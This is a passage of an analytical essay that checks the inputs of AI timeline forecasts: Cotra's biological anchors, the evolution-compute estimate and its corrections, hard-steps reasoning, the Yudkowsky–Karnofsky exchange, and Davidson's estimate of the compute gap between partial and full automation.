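The 2 × 10^19 seconds in the fifth step equal about 20 billion human lifetimes of 32 years. By Cotra's count, GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes of experience and AlphaStar on 10,000. The neural-network anchors thus assume that machines do about as much computation per second as brains but need vastly more experience. The lifetime anchor allows machines a total disadvantage of only a factor of 1,000. Much of the disagreement between these two kinds of anchor is about data efficiency, which depends partly on whether a person's training includes learning done by evolution as well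 as the 32 years of life.

### Testing the steps

According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best way to train a language model with a fixed amount of computation is to use about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Later analyses have largely upheld this ratio. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, it implies 6 × 10^15 tokens. Cotra equates GPT-3's 300 billion tokens with about 100 billion subjective seconds, or three tokens a second, so training would last 2 × 10^15 subjective seconds. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, that takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP, close to her short-horizon median of 10^31. So for a network that learns by predicting text, her arithmetic from the parameter count onwards agrees well with later evidence.

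The Chinchilla scaling law doesn't establish whether such a network would be transformative. It relates computation to how well a model predicts text, and nobody knows how good the predictions must be before the model can transform an economy. The law is also being extrapolated very far, to 6 × 10^15 tokens, which is 20,000 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. And because the law makes data grow in proportion to parameters, α rises from 0.8 to 1, so an error of one order of magnitude in the brain estimate changes the computation required for training by two orders of magnitude.

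The horizon is harder to test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long people need for the tasks that AI can complete. Scott Alexander uses these measurements in his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. By 2026, AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and was progressing through those that take hours. Alexander concludes that this rules out the short horizon. He also thinks a horizon of years is unlikely, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks.

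METR's measure differs from Cotra's horizon. METR estimates how long a person would take to do a task that a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed during training to tell whether a change to the model helps or hurts. A model could learn mostly by predicting the next word, with feedback many times a minute, and still complete a job that takes a person hours. That would be evidence for the short horizon. But developers now also train models with feedback on longer tasks, so METR's results don't settle whether the horizon is short or long. Researchers have varied the horizon directly in a toy task that uses images of handwritten digits, but that task is very different from work whose outcome takes months to judge.

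The choice of horizon may matter less to Cotra's median forecast than this uncertainty suggests. Astral Codex Ten points out that removing every anchor except the one with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The choice matters more to someone who thinks either the short or the long horizon is right.

The growth of training runs since 2020 has partly tested the lifetime anchor. Astral Codex Ten puts GPT-3's training at about 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and cites estimates, based on Epoch AI's data, that effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would have reached about 10^28 effective FLOP in 2025 and 10^29 in 2026, which is past the anchor's median, but AGI had still not arrived. The distribution is wide enough that this doesn't rule out the anchor. However, if Cotra repeated her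 argument about what companies could already have trained, she would now have to remove much more of the distribution. If the same growth continues, the largest runs will pass the short-horizon median in about 2028.

Cotra's evidence against the genome anchor also needs updating. Mice have about as much DNA as people. So if the genome determined the cost of learning to learn, she calculated, developers in 2020 could have spent little more than $2 million on a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does. Nobody had produced one. She estimated that an ordinary network of the same size would have cost about $200 million, so it was unsurprising that nobody had built it. Her objection was fair in 2020, but AI systems have since become far more capable, so a critic would have to repeat the test with current ones.

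The fixed ratio of parameters to FLOP/s has become less reliable. Many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each word passes through only a small part of the network. Cotra mentioned an early example, GShard, as an exception to her rule. Developers can add parameters to such a model with little extra computation per word, so the brain's FLOP/s no longer determine how many parameters to expect. It is also unclear whether the scaling formula should count all the parameters or only those used for each word.

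No machine yet does everything a human brain does, so nobody can test directly whether that would take about as much computation as the brain uses. Comparisons with smaller brains offer a partial test. In 2020 Cotra noted that her framework implied the best AI models should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she found this not obviously inconsistent with what she saw. A mouse has about 10^12 synapses. If a network with 10^12 parameters can write software that would take a person hours, comparing its size with a mouse brain's is a poor way to predict how well it programs. A defender of the anchor could reply that a mouse also finds food and avoids predators in places it has never seen, and that there is no agreed scale for comparing those abilities with programming.

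## Checking inputs taken from evolution

The evolution anchor is the largest of Cotra's six estimates, at 10^41 FLOP. It is an estimate of the computation that animal nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans, assuming that developers' methods would be about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other hypothesis. Forecasters also use this number as an upper bound on the computation transformative AI could require, and that use needs separate evidence.

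### How Cotra arrives at 10^41 FLOP

Cotra multiplies three quantities:

evolution's FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at one time × FLOP/s per animal

Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first neurons to the split between animals and other complex organisms, about 600 million years (roughly 10^16 seconds) ago. She uses the nematode, a tiny worm, as her typical animal for the other two quantities. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today range from 10^20 to 10^22, and she uses 10^21. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. The product is 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

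Nematodes belong in a history of intelligence because they are so numerous that they outweigh animals with large brains. The last row of this comparison uses the estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) that the human population before agriculture was below 10 million.

| Animals | Number alive | FLOP/s each | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
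| Humans today | 7 × 10^9 | 10^15 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Humans before agriculture | Under 10^7 | 10^15 | Under 10^22 |

People today together perform nearly as much computation as nematodes, but for almost all of evolutionary history there were few people or none. Even if a human brain performed a hundred times more computation than Cotra assumes, the total over evolutionary history would stay near 10^41 FLOP. The evolution anchor therefore hardly depends on Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, but it does depend on a similar conversion from synapses to computation, because Cotra's figures for worms and for people both imply between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per synapse.

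Cotra calls her typical animal, a nematode, the "average ancestor". Humans do not descend from nematodes, so she assumes that our real ancestors lived in populations as large as those of today's nematodes and had nervous systems about as small.

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead, and insects dominate their count. They assumed that each of the 10^19 insects has the brain of a fruit fly, with 10^5 neurons, and added a factor of ten for other animals. This gives 10^25 neurons alive at a time, which they intended as a high estimate. Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10^10 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Simulating all of them for a billion years takes between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, so Cotra's figure is just below the bottom of the range.

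Their published range, 10^31 to 10^44, is the speed in FLOP/s of a machine that would finish the simulation in one year, not the total FLOP required. Multiplying it by 3 × 10^7, the number of seconds in a year, gives a total that can be compared with Cotra's figure. The lower end looks like a mistake, since their own inputs give 10^34.

### The figure of 10^45 and other corrections

Some accounts put the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, but that is not Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, attribute it to Ege Erdil, who started from the energy that the Earth receives from the sun, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space, Landauer's principle would allow that energy to erase about 10^47 bits a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

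- 2 to 3 OOMs because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- 4 to 5 OOMs because real systems use far more than the minimum energy
- 2 to 3 OOMs because most of the energy played no part in evolution
- 2 OOMs because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

He arrived at 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning allows a total from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

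Ahuja and Schmidt instead converted the energy at the efficiency of a human brain or body and reported upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. These results are hard to reproduce from their description. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, so a billion years of the Earth's energy would yield about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Their lower figures must depend on further deductions. Their work is an unpolished draft and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Cotra's number.

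Another correction adds the computation needed to simulate the environment. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objected that nobody can calculate how neurons behave without also simulating the environment that stimulates them. Training a Go program likewise requires keeping track of the board as well as running the network. He suggested estimating the extra computation from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and from the atmospheric models that run on supercomputers. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that a billion years of simulation would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the game and at least 4 × 10^29 for the atmosphere, both negligible compared with 10^41.

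But that covers only one environment, which 10^21 worms would have to share. If each worm needed its own world, and each world took as much compute as Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or fifty million times Cotra's total. Simulating the environment takes more compute than simulating the worms if it needs more than 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. Sempere's correction could therefore be trivial or enormous, depending on how much programmers could simplify the simulated world and how many worms could share it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours on this question without finding a reliable answer. Shulman and Bostrom expect simple worlds to be enough, because an environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

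At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom. The estimate assumes 1 FLOP/s per atom, 10^28 atoms in each of 10^10 people, and a factor of a million for the rest of life and its surroundings, for a total of 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider 1 FLOP/s per atom much too low and the factor of a million arbitrary, and they doubt that every atom mattered.

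The table lists the corrections they collected. Jennifer Lin proposed the one about brain designs, and Marius Hobbhahn the one about evolutionary search.

| Correction | Proposed change | Resulting anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Add one simulated environment | 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP more | 10^41 |
| Count the Earth's energy instead of neurons | Replaces Cotra's sum | 10^45 |
| Simulate every atom | Replaces Cotra's sum | 10^60 |
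| Allow for luck in human evolution | 0 to 6 OOMs more | 10^41 to 10^47 |
| Include the search through possible brain designs | More, by an unknown amount | Not given |
| Allow for the inefficiency of evolutionary search | Weight falls from 10% to 3% | 10^41 |
| Allow for new paradigms in AI | From a delay of over 30 years to discarding all the anchors | Not given |

These corrections should not be added together, because they apply to different quantities. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish what evolution actually took from what it would take people to simulate something like it. Erdil's energy budget concerns the first, and Sempere's objection concerns the second.

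### Estimate and ceiling

None of these corrections would change Cotra's median forecast much. Most of the evolution anchor's distribution already lies above her overall median of 10^35 FLOP, so moving it higher leaves almost the same probability on each side of that median. Sempere himself suggested that most readers change their views by only about 0.1% to 10%. He cared about the anchor because he found it persuasive as an upper bound. He thought that anyone who used as much computation as evolution did would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as a human.

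Cotra uses the number both as an estimate, at the centre of one of six hypotheses, and as a ceiling. The ceiling supports her judgement that there is a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of compute, or less, would be enough. For the other 10%, she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century. She thought 25% would also be defensible for this remainder, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

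An estimate is wrong if the true value is far above or below it, while a ceiling is wrong only if the true value is higher. The plentiful evidence that evolution was wasteful therefore counts against the estimate but supports the ceiling. Natural selection often works against intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom add that much selection went into contests unrelated to intelligence, such as those between immune systems and parasites, and that lethal mutations keep recurring. They think an engineer could easily avoid such waste, but they can't say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

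The record of AI also makes 10^41 FLOP look far too high as an estimate, at least for the abilities that AI already has. Cotra estimates that training AlphaStar took less computation than ancestral nervous systems performed in one second. She notes that if developers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which resembled tiny jellyfish. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution. The largest training runs in 2025, at 10^28 effective FLOP, correspond to only 17 minutes.

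Cotra agreed that developers could probably improve on evolution, but she left the evolution anchor at 10^41. She suspected that her count was too low in other ways. For example, simulating the DNA of ancestors with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She called leaving the number alone "an easy fudge" to make up for this. She also noticed that lowering the anchor by several orders of magnitude would put it below the long-horizon anchor of 10^38, even though the evolution anchor is meant to represent less efficient methods. The anchor therefore matches her calculation partly because she chose not to adjust it.

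### Observer selection and hard steps

A ceiling based on evolution also assumes that evolution would produce intelligence again if someone reran it. Its success on Earth is limited evidence for this because of a selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe. Every intelligent species will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one planet in 10^1000, because nobody is on the other planets to notice the failure. Our existence alone therefore cannot show which case is true. The same effect weakens the argument, made by the philosopher David Chalmers among others, that if evolution could produce human intelligence, people can probably produce it too.

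How serious this is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. The Self-Indication Assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. It therefore supports the view that intelligence evolves easily almost before anyone looks at the evidence, which some people find objectionable. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist. This gives easy evolution no such advantage, so the evidence has to come from the history of life. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this history is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but rules out many particular ways in which it could have been hard.

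If evolution succeeds on one planet in a million, one success would take about a million separate reruns. That multiplies the anchor by the same factor, to 10^47 FLOP.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that evolution needed a lot of luck. The sun will last about 10 billion years, and humans appeared about halfway through. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, Carter reasoned, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took about as long as the sun lasts, two unrelated processes would have the same timescale by coincidence. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer, so on most planets the star dies before it evolves, and where it does evolve, it tends to evolve late. He explained this by a small number of "hard steps", each necessary for intelligence and each unlikely in the time available. The chance of completing n such steps within a time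 t grows roughly as t^n.

This formula makes the multiplier smaller than it first appears. The economist Robin Hanson's median scenario has about six hard steps and one civilisation that spreads through space for every 10^20 planets. Running 10^20 separate Earths would add 20 OOMs to the compute required. With six steps, however, a single run lasting 10^(20/6), or about 2,000, times as long would be about as likely to succeed and would add only 3.3 OOMs. With three steps, it would add 6.7. This calculation illustrates the principle and is not a published estimate. Erdil combined Hanson's model with the same advantage of long runs over parallel ones and put the correction at no more than about 6 OOMs.

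Only the steps after the first neurons matter here, because AI developers don't have to repeat the origin of life. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Only the last falls clearly within the period that Cotra counts.

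Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about that period. The last common ancestor of octopuses, crows and elephants resembled a flatworm, so evolution reached their level of intelligence several times. Shulman's slides list three possible explanations: human intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve; the step from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be hard; or the ancestor may already have had an unusually extensible brain, which we observe only because we descend from it. Erdil argued against a recent hard step. Hanson's model spaces hard steps about evenly, which puts the last one around 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence arose within the past 10 million years, the anchor needs no correction for luck.

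Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. The five candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly, at intervals of roughly 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, as Carter's model predicts. But the model assumes that nothing else delayed us. They propose that the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for humans and for some of our necessary predecessors, and that each became possible only when conditions changed. We would then have arrived late because the planet changed slowly, however easy the steps were. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it. If they are right, the multiplier for luck could disappear. Cotra's total might even be too high, because it would include computation from periods when the environment did not yet allow the next step.

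### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the comparison with biology altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988 with Hans Moravec. Moravec had estimated the brain's computation at 10^13 operations per second and expected AI to match people in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. Yudkowsky's character replies that the date depends on the available computing power, people's knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power needed at each level of knowledge. The character argues that Moravec could extrapolate only the available computing power, and that the brain shows how much computation biology needed, using methods very unlike those of engineers. The fictional Moravec answers that being wrong by a factor of 1,000 would move his date by only ten years.

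A later character in Yudkowsky's dialogue adds up the computation of every brain before modern humans and gets about 10^43 operations, a figure Yudkowsky says he remembers only roughly. Yudkowsky's own character replies that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people accept the comparison of computation only because they know less about how brains and chips compute.

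Karnofsky replied that Cotra's framework sets bounds on the date and does not try to pinpoint it. He argued that once developers can afford one method that works, they will succeed by that method or a cheaper one. A new paradigm could therefore bring AI earlier without contradicting the upper bound. He also defended Moravec, whose forecast he found impressive compared with the common assumption that such technology was nowhere close.

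Yudkowsky had already answered part of this. A calculation gives a ceiling only if its method would work at all, and he suspected a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving before long. Karnofsky thought a similar design would probably work, given decades of further innovation. They disagree mainly about whether the method would work, which has little to do with the amount of computation in a brain.

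Yudkowsky's objection is strong against 10^41 as an estimate, since developers do not train AI by evolving worms, but it is weaker against the ceiling. He calls the figure of 10^43 a predictable overestimate, because knowledge accumulates and people find methods that need less compute. A figure that is predictably too high can still serve as a ceiling.

But his comparison with energy shows how a biological ceiling can fail. The brain produces human intelligence with 20 watts, but that isn't a ceiling for AI developers, because they can't build hardware as efficient as the brain. A ceiling in FLOP has to measure what a computer would need to reproduce evolution, regardless of what evolution itself used. Erdil's energy budget doesn't measure this because, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a physical process may take more energy than the process itself.

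### What a valid ceiling requires

For 10^41 FLOP to be a ceiling on the cost of rerunning evolution, four conditions must hold:

1. **The count is complete.** It must cover bodies, their development and the environment as well as nervous systems. Cotra avoids part of this problem by assuming that developers already have the data and environments they need.
2. **The exchange rate is high enough.** Her figure allows about 1 FLOP/s per synapse. If a rerun needed the most detailed neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom consider, the total would be ten OOMs higher.
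3. **A rerun would probably succeed.** A hard step between the first neurons and humans would raise the expected cost, perhaps by several OOMs.
4. **Developers could set it up.** They would need to know which simple creatures to start from, how genes should build brains and which behaviour to reward. Cotra's definition gives them two to five years with the ideas of 2020, and extra computation would not supply this knowledge.

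Nobody has established all four. The ceiling could still hold if deliberate design saves more than the count leaves out, and Shulman and Bostrom's 5 to 25 OOMs would offset most of the corrections above. That is a judgement about what engineers can do, and the history of life provides little evidence for it. A forecaster who uses 10^41 as the top of a prior's range relies on the same judgement.

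## Checking the gap between partial and full automation

The effective FLOP gap is how much more compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them. Davidson ranks it second, after the training requirement, among inputs that are very important but very uncertain. Nobody has measured the compute needed at either level, so he collected eight considerations and gave each a weight from 1 to 5 in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

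### The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude

| Consideration | Gap in the summary | Gap in the full report | Weight | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | Under about 9 OOMs, with the next row | At most 12 OOMs | 5 | Mostly analogy, through Cotra |
| Limits of existing AI | See above | Tightens the bound | 3 | AI evidence and judgement |
| Training compute across different domains | About 5, with the next row | About 5, perhaps 8 | 4 | AI evidence and judgement |
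| Training compute within one domain | See above | About 5 | 3 | AI evidence and judgement |
| Brain size across animals | About 2, with the next row | About 3, perhaps 1 | 2 | Analogy |
| Brain size across people | See above | 2 to 3, perhaps 0.5 | 3 | Analogy |
| Horizon length | Over 5 | Over 5 | 2 | Cotra's concept, applied by judgement |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | Smaller | Smaller | 4 | Judgement about workplaces |
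| Overall | About 4 (1 to 8) | About 4 (1 to 8) | | |

The first two rows only rule out very large gaps. When Davidson wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With a requirement of 10^36, the gap could then be at most 11.5 OOMs. He also thought that a run of 10^27 effective FLOP, some 300 times larger, would still fall short of the 20% mark, which lowers the limit to 9. (Davidson's summary gives the first limit as 7.5, which doesn't follow from the numbers beside it. It does match a different calculation in the full report, where he extrapolates the growth of AI's economic value and puts the 20% mark above 3 × 10^28.)

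For the comparison across domains, Davidson used Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of GPT language models' scores on a set of benchmarks. Passing 90% on the hardest benchmark would take 4 to 5 OOMs more training compute than passing it on the easiest. Davidson took 4, because one of the benchmarks closely resembles the models' training task. He subtracted 1 OOM because of the Chinchilla scaling law, under which models improve faster with compute. Then he added 2, because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, while jobs vary much more. His result of 5 OOMs therefore includes 3 OOMs of adjustments, in opposite directions, to an extrapolation of 4.

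He found another sign of large differences between domains in the amount of compute needed for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. AlphaStar had about as many parameters as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, but took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while GPT-1 took 10^19. If some jobs need that kind of training and others don't, the gap could exceed 4 OOMs for this reason alone.

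For language tasks, Davidson compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, since people who had used both could judge how much better GPT-3 was. GPT-3 had about 100 times the training compute and, he assumed, algorithms three times as efficient, for a total of about 2.5 OOMs. His "extremely rough sense" was that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do all of them. That makes 5 OOMs, or about 4 after another correction for Chinchilla. This estimate, too, is a measured quantity, the compute, multiplied by an impression of how far apart two models felt.

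The last consideration is about the jobs themselves and involves no analogy. If an organisation has to reorganise a whole job to hand over one step, it may gain little from AI that can write a presentation but can't research or plan it. Davidson illustrates this with 100 small tasks, of which every job requires 90. Suppose AI learns the tasks in random order and is no use in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. On average, a job reaches that point when AI has learned 89 of the 100, so there is hardly any time between partial and full automation. The effect depends on how quickly workplaces adapt. They would have time to reorganise if crossing the gap took many decades, but Davidson's model gives less than 20 years even for a large gap.

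An average gives some idea of what each of these considerations contributes, though Davidson doesn't say he averaged them. With 2.5 for brain size across people and 5 for horizon length, the weighted mean of the five numerical estimates is 4.2 OOMs, or 5.0 without the two brain comparisons. The difficulty of partial automation would reduce either number by an unknown amount. Davidson also uses the brain to limit the top of his range, rejecting gaps much above 5 OOMs because they clash with how IQ scales with brain size. His best guess also depends on the training requirement, which is itself derived largely from the brain. He guesses 2 to 3 OOMs if AGI takes 10^30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it takes 10^38 or more.

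### From brain size to training compute

Davidson took the argument about human brains largely from Paul Christiano. Studies of brain volume and intelligence suggest that a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 extra IQ points (rounded to 5 in the summary). A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, since 1.1^24 is roughly 10. This adds up to about 110 IQ points at 4.5 points per increase, or 120 at 5. Davidson thinks that someone with an IQ of 45 could do less than 20% of cognitive tasks by value, and that someone 110 points higher, with an IQ of 155, could do practically all of them.

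He then assumes that making an AI model larger has the same effect as making a brain larger, and converts model size to training compute in two ways. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model ten times larger also needs ten times more data, so training takes 100 times more compute and the gap is 2 OOMs. The second way assumes that training compute grows like the computation a brain performs while learning. People with larger brains don't have longer childhoods, so a model ten times larger would need only ten times more compute, and the gap would be 1 OOM. A narrower IQ range, from 70 to 125, would halve both gaps.

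All of these results follow from one formula:

gap = k × IQ range ÷ (24.2 × s)

Here, s is the number of IQ points that are associated with a 10% larger brain, and k is 2 for the Chinchilla conversion and 1 for the lifetime conversion.

The numbers for chimpanzees are less precise. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and slightly more than three times as many synapses. Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software", which makes the total difference tenfold. Under Chinchilla scaling, a tenfold difference corresponds to 2 OOMs of training compute. In the lifetime version it corresponds to 1 OOM, because he assumes that chimpanzees and people spend about equally long learning. These figures are estimates of the gap if the step from chimpanzee to human covers everything between 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks.

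Davidson also estimated the gap using rats. Their brains are 2 OOMs smaller than ours, or 3 after allowing for software, and humans take about 1.5 OOMs longer to grow up. The gap is 6 OOMs under the Chinchilla conversion and 4.5 under the lifetime one. He thought it "not crazy" that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, though he found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible. The estimate therefore ranges from 1 to 6 OOMs depending on the animal, and no measurement shows which animal, if any, would be at the 20% mark.

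### Testing the brain comparison

The 4.5 points come from a correlation, but Davidson needs to know how much intelligence would rise if someone enlarged a brain and changed nothing else. Good nutrition or health in childhood might increase both brain size and test scores without one causing the other. If only half of the slope is causal, the Chinchilla version of the gap doubles from 2 OOMs to 4. The correlation is also modest. If brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10% of its average, a slope of 4.5 points means a correlation of 0.3, so volume accounts for only 9% of the variation in IQ.

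One correction, which Davidson left out of his estimate, would narrow the gap instead. Neurons are less densely packed in larger human brains. In a study of 94 brains that he cites, an 85% larger volume corresponded to only 61% more neurons. If computation depends on the number of neurons, 10% more computation would correspond to 5.8 more IQ points, and the gap would shrink to about 1.6 OOMs.

The extrapolation is harder to defend than the slope. Most adult brains differ in volume by well under a factor of two, but the argument extends the trend to a factor of ten. IQ has no clear meaning over that range, because tests score people relative to others, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 155 means that about one person in 8,000 scores as high. The same slope also gives odd results for chimpanzees. With a brain a third of the average human size, a chimpanzee would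 have an IQ of about 48, near the level where Davidson thinks a person could do almost 20% of cognitive tasks. With his allowance for software, its IQ would be below zero. The argument requires that size be the main difference between the species and that the slope be constant, so these results imply that at least one of those assumptions is false.

Language and culture are obvious candidates to explain the rest of the difference. People learn from words and tools that earlier generations developed, while chimpanzees learn mostly from their own experience and their group's. Language models train on human writing from the start, so they have much of this inherited knowledge well before the 20% mark. We therefore can't use a jump that our ancestors made by acquiring language to predict what another OOM of compute will do.

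Another difference is that AI developers select for useful abilities at every stage, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for economic usefulness. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* discusses whether the apparent jump from chimpanzees to humans came from the odd route evolution took or from the nature of intelligence. The post attributes the first view to Christiano and infers from it that some 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture should make many species much better at accumulating it, without larger brains. Nobody can run that experiment, but the answer determines how much the comparison can tell us about AI. If Christiano is right, chimpanzees lack these abilities because evolution did not select for them, and we shouldn't expect a similar jump in AI.

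The AI record is a more direct check on the claim that 2 OOMs are enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute grew around a millionfold, or 6 OOMs, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It describes GPT-2 as barely coherent on basic questions and GPT-4 as a useful assistant that knew more than any living person. By Davidson's slope and the Chinchilla conversion, 6 OOMs correspond to more than 300 IQ points, yet GPT-4 was still far from able to do all cognitive tasks. A defender could say that GPT-2 was so far below the human range that even 300 points didn't get GPT-4 through it, but if so, IQ points were a poor unit for the progress that did occur.

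The main weakness is the assumption that tasks can be ranked by how much general intelligence they need. Under that assumption, AI would learn tasks in the same order as people, and the gap would be the extra compute needed to go from the easiest 20% to the hardest. But AI's strengths are very different from people's. Davidson's example is that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. AI may therefore reach 20% of tasks while it is still poor at many things that most people find easy, and those weaknesses may delay automation of the last few per cent for a long time. Both effects widen the gap. Davidson raised the brain-size estimate from about 1 OOM to between 2 and 3 to account for this, but the brain data don't determine how large the correction should be.

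### How far apart novices and experts are

A related argument doesn't use the IQ arithmetic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, people of low intelligence can do perhaps 20% of jobs, and their brains differ from those of very clever people by less than one order of magnitude of compute. If so, AI that reached the bottom of the human range should pass the top soon afterwards. The article also gives the objection that AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays, which many people can't, so it does not enter the human range at the bottom.

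Games offer a way to test this gap, because people have long recorded how well humans and computers play them. AI Impacts, the research group that estimated the brain's communication speed, collected the dates.

| Task | Range | Years AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 |
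| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 |
| ImageNet image classification | Untrained to trained human | 3 |

The early dates are approximate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first beginner-level programs to about 1956, and certainly before 1961, so the crossing that ended in 1994 took at least 33 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) establishes only that programs reached beginner level before 1987. The starting point for StarCraft is doubtful for a different reason. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), the opponent built into the 1998 game had information that a normal player doesn't get. The project behind *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to time more of these crossings but changed course, partly because, for some tasks,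 researchers had compared programs only with experts.

Even so, AI has sometimes taken decades to progress from beginner to champion level, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the human range is so narrow that AI jumps over it. AI crossed the range quickly in image classification, where it had a large set of labelled pictures to train on and the bottom of the range was an untrained human who could already recognise most everyday objects.

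To convert these years roughly into compute, we can assume that the computing power available to programmers doubled every two years. On that assumption, it grew by 7.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) while AI crossed the range in chess, 5.7 in draughts, at least 4.5 in Go, about 3 in StarCraft and less than half an OOM in image classification. Better algorithms would add to these hardware gains.

Davidson measured the range in Go directly and got a much smaller number. Go strength is often given as an Elo rating, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games for every one lost. The best player is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur. In the published results for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points. The 2,800-point gap is therefore equivalent to 4 to 9 doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs.

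The human range in Go spans 1 to 3 OOMs of computing power for AlphaGo's design, but crossing it historically took more than 4.5 OOMs of hardware growth, probably because older programs gained much less from extra computing power. If so, the width of the range depends on the algorithm. This supports the objection by Davidson's reviewer that a better algorithm can help more in larger training runs. For takeoff, the steep modern curve is probably the better guide if the methods in use at the 20% mark can also reach full automation. If the last tasks need new methods, the long history of Go is the better guide.

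### Whether games resemble jobs

Most of the skill range in a game has no economic counterpart, because nobody pays a beginner to play Go. Davidson therefore also tried a range from slightly below professional level to the best in the world, which covers 1,400 Elo points. Crossing it takes only 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. For the same reason, game histories probably overstate how long AI takes to go from employable in an occupation to the best at it.

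In other respects, games make AI progress look easier than it is. A program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately whether it won. A manager who reorganises a department may wait a year for the result, and can't repeat the year with a different plan. Many jobs also demand more reliability than games do. A driver who crashes on one trip in a hundred is dangerous, even though losing one game in a hundred would be an excellent record in Go.

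The larger problem is that a game is one task. The effective FLOP gap covers all tasks, from the easiest for AI to the hardest, so it could be wide even if AI crossed the skill range of each task quickly. For example, if AI needed 1 OOM to go from barely employable to expert in each occupation, but entered the easiest occupation at 10^28 FLOP and the hardest at 10^35 (both invented numbers), the gap would be several OOMs however quickly AI improved within each occupation. Davidson gives the Go result little influence for this reason, and treats the evidence from single domains as a lower bound of about 4 OOMs. Game histories are therefore better evidence against the claim that people are all nearly alike than for any particular size of gap.

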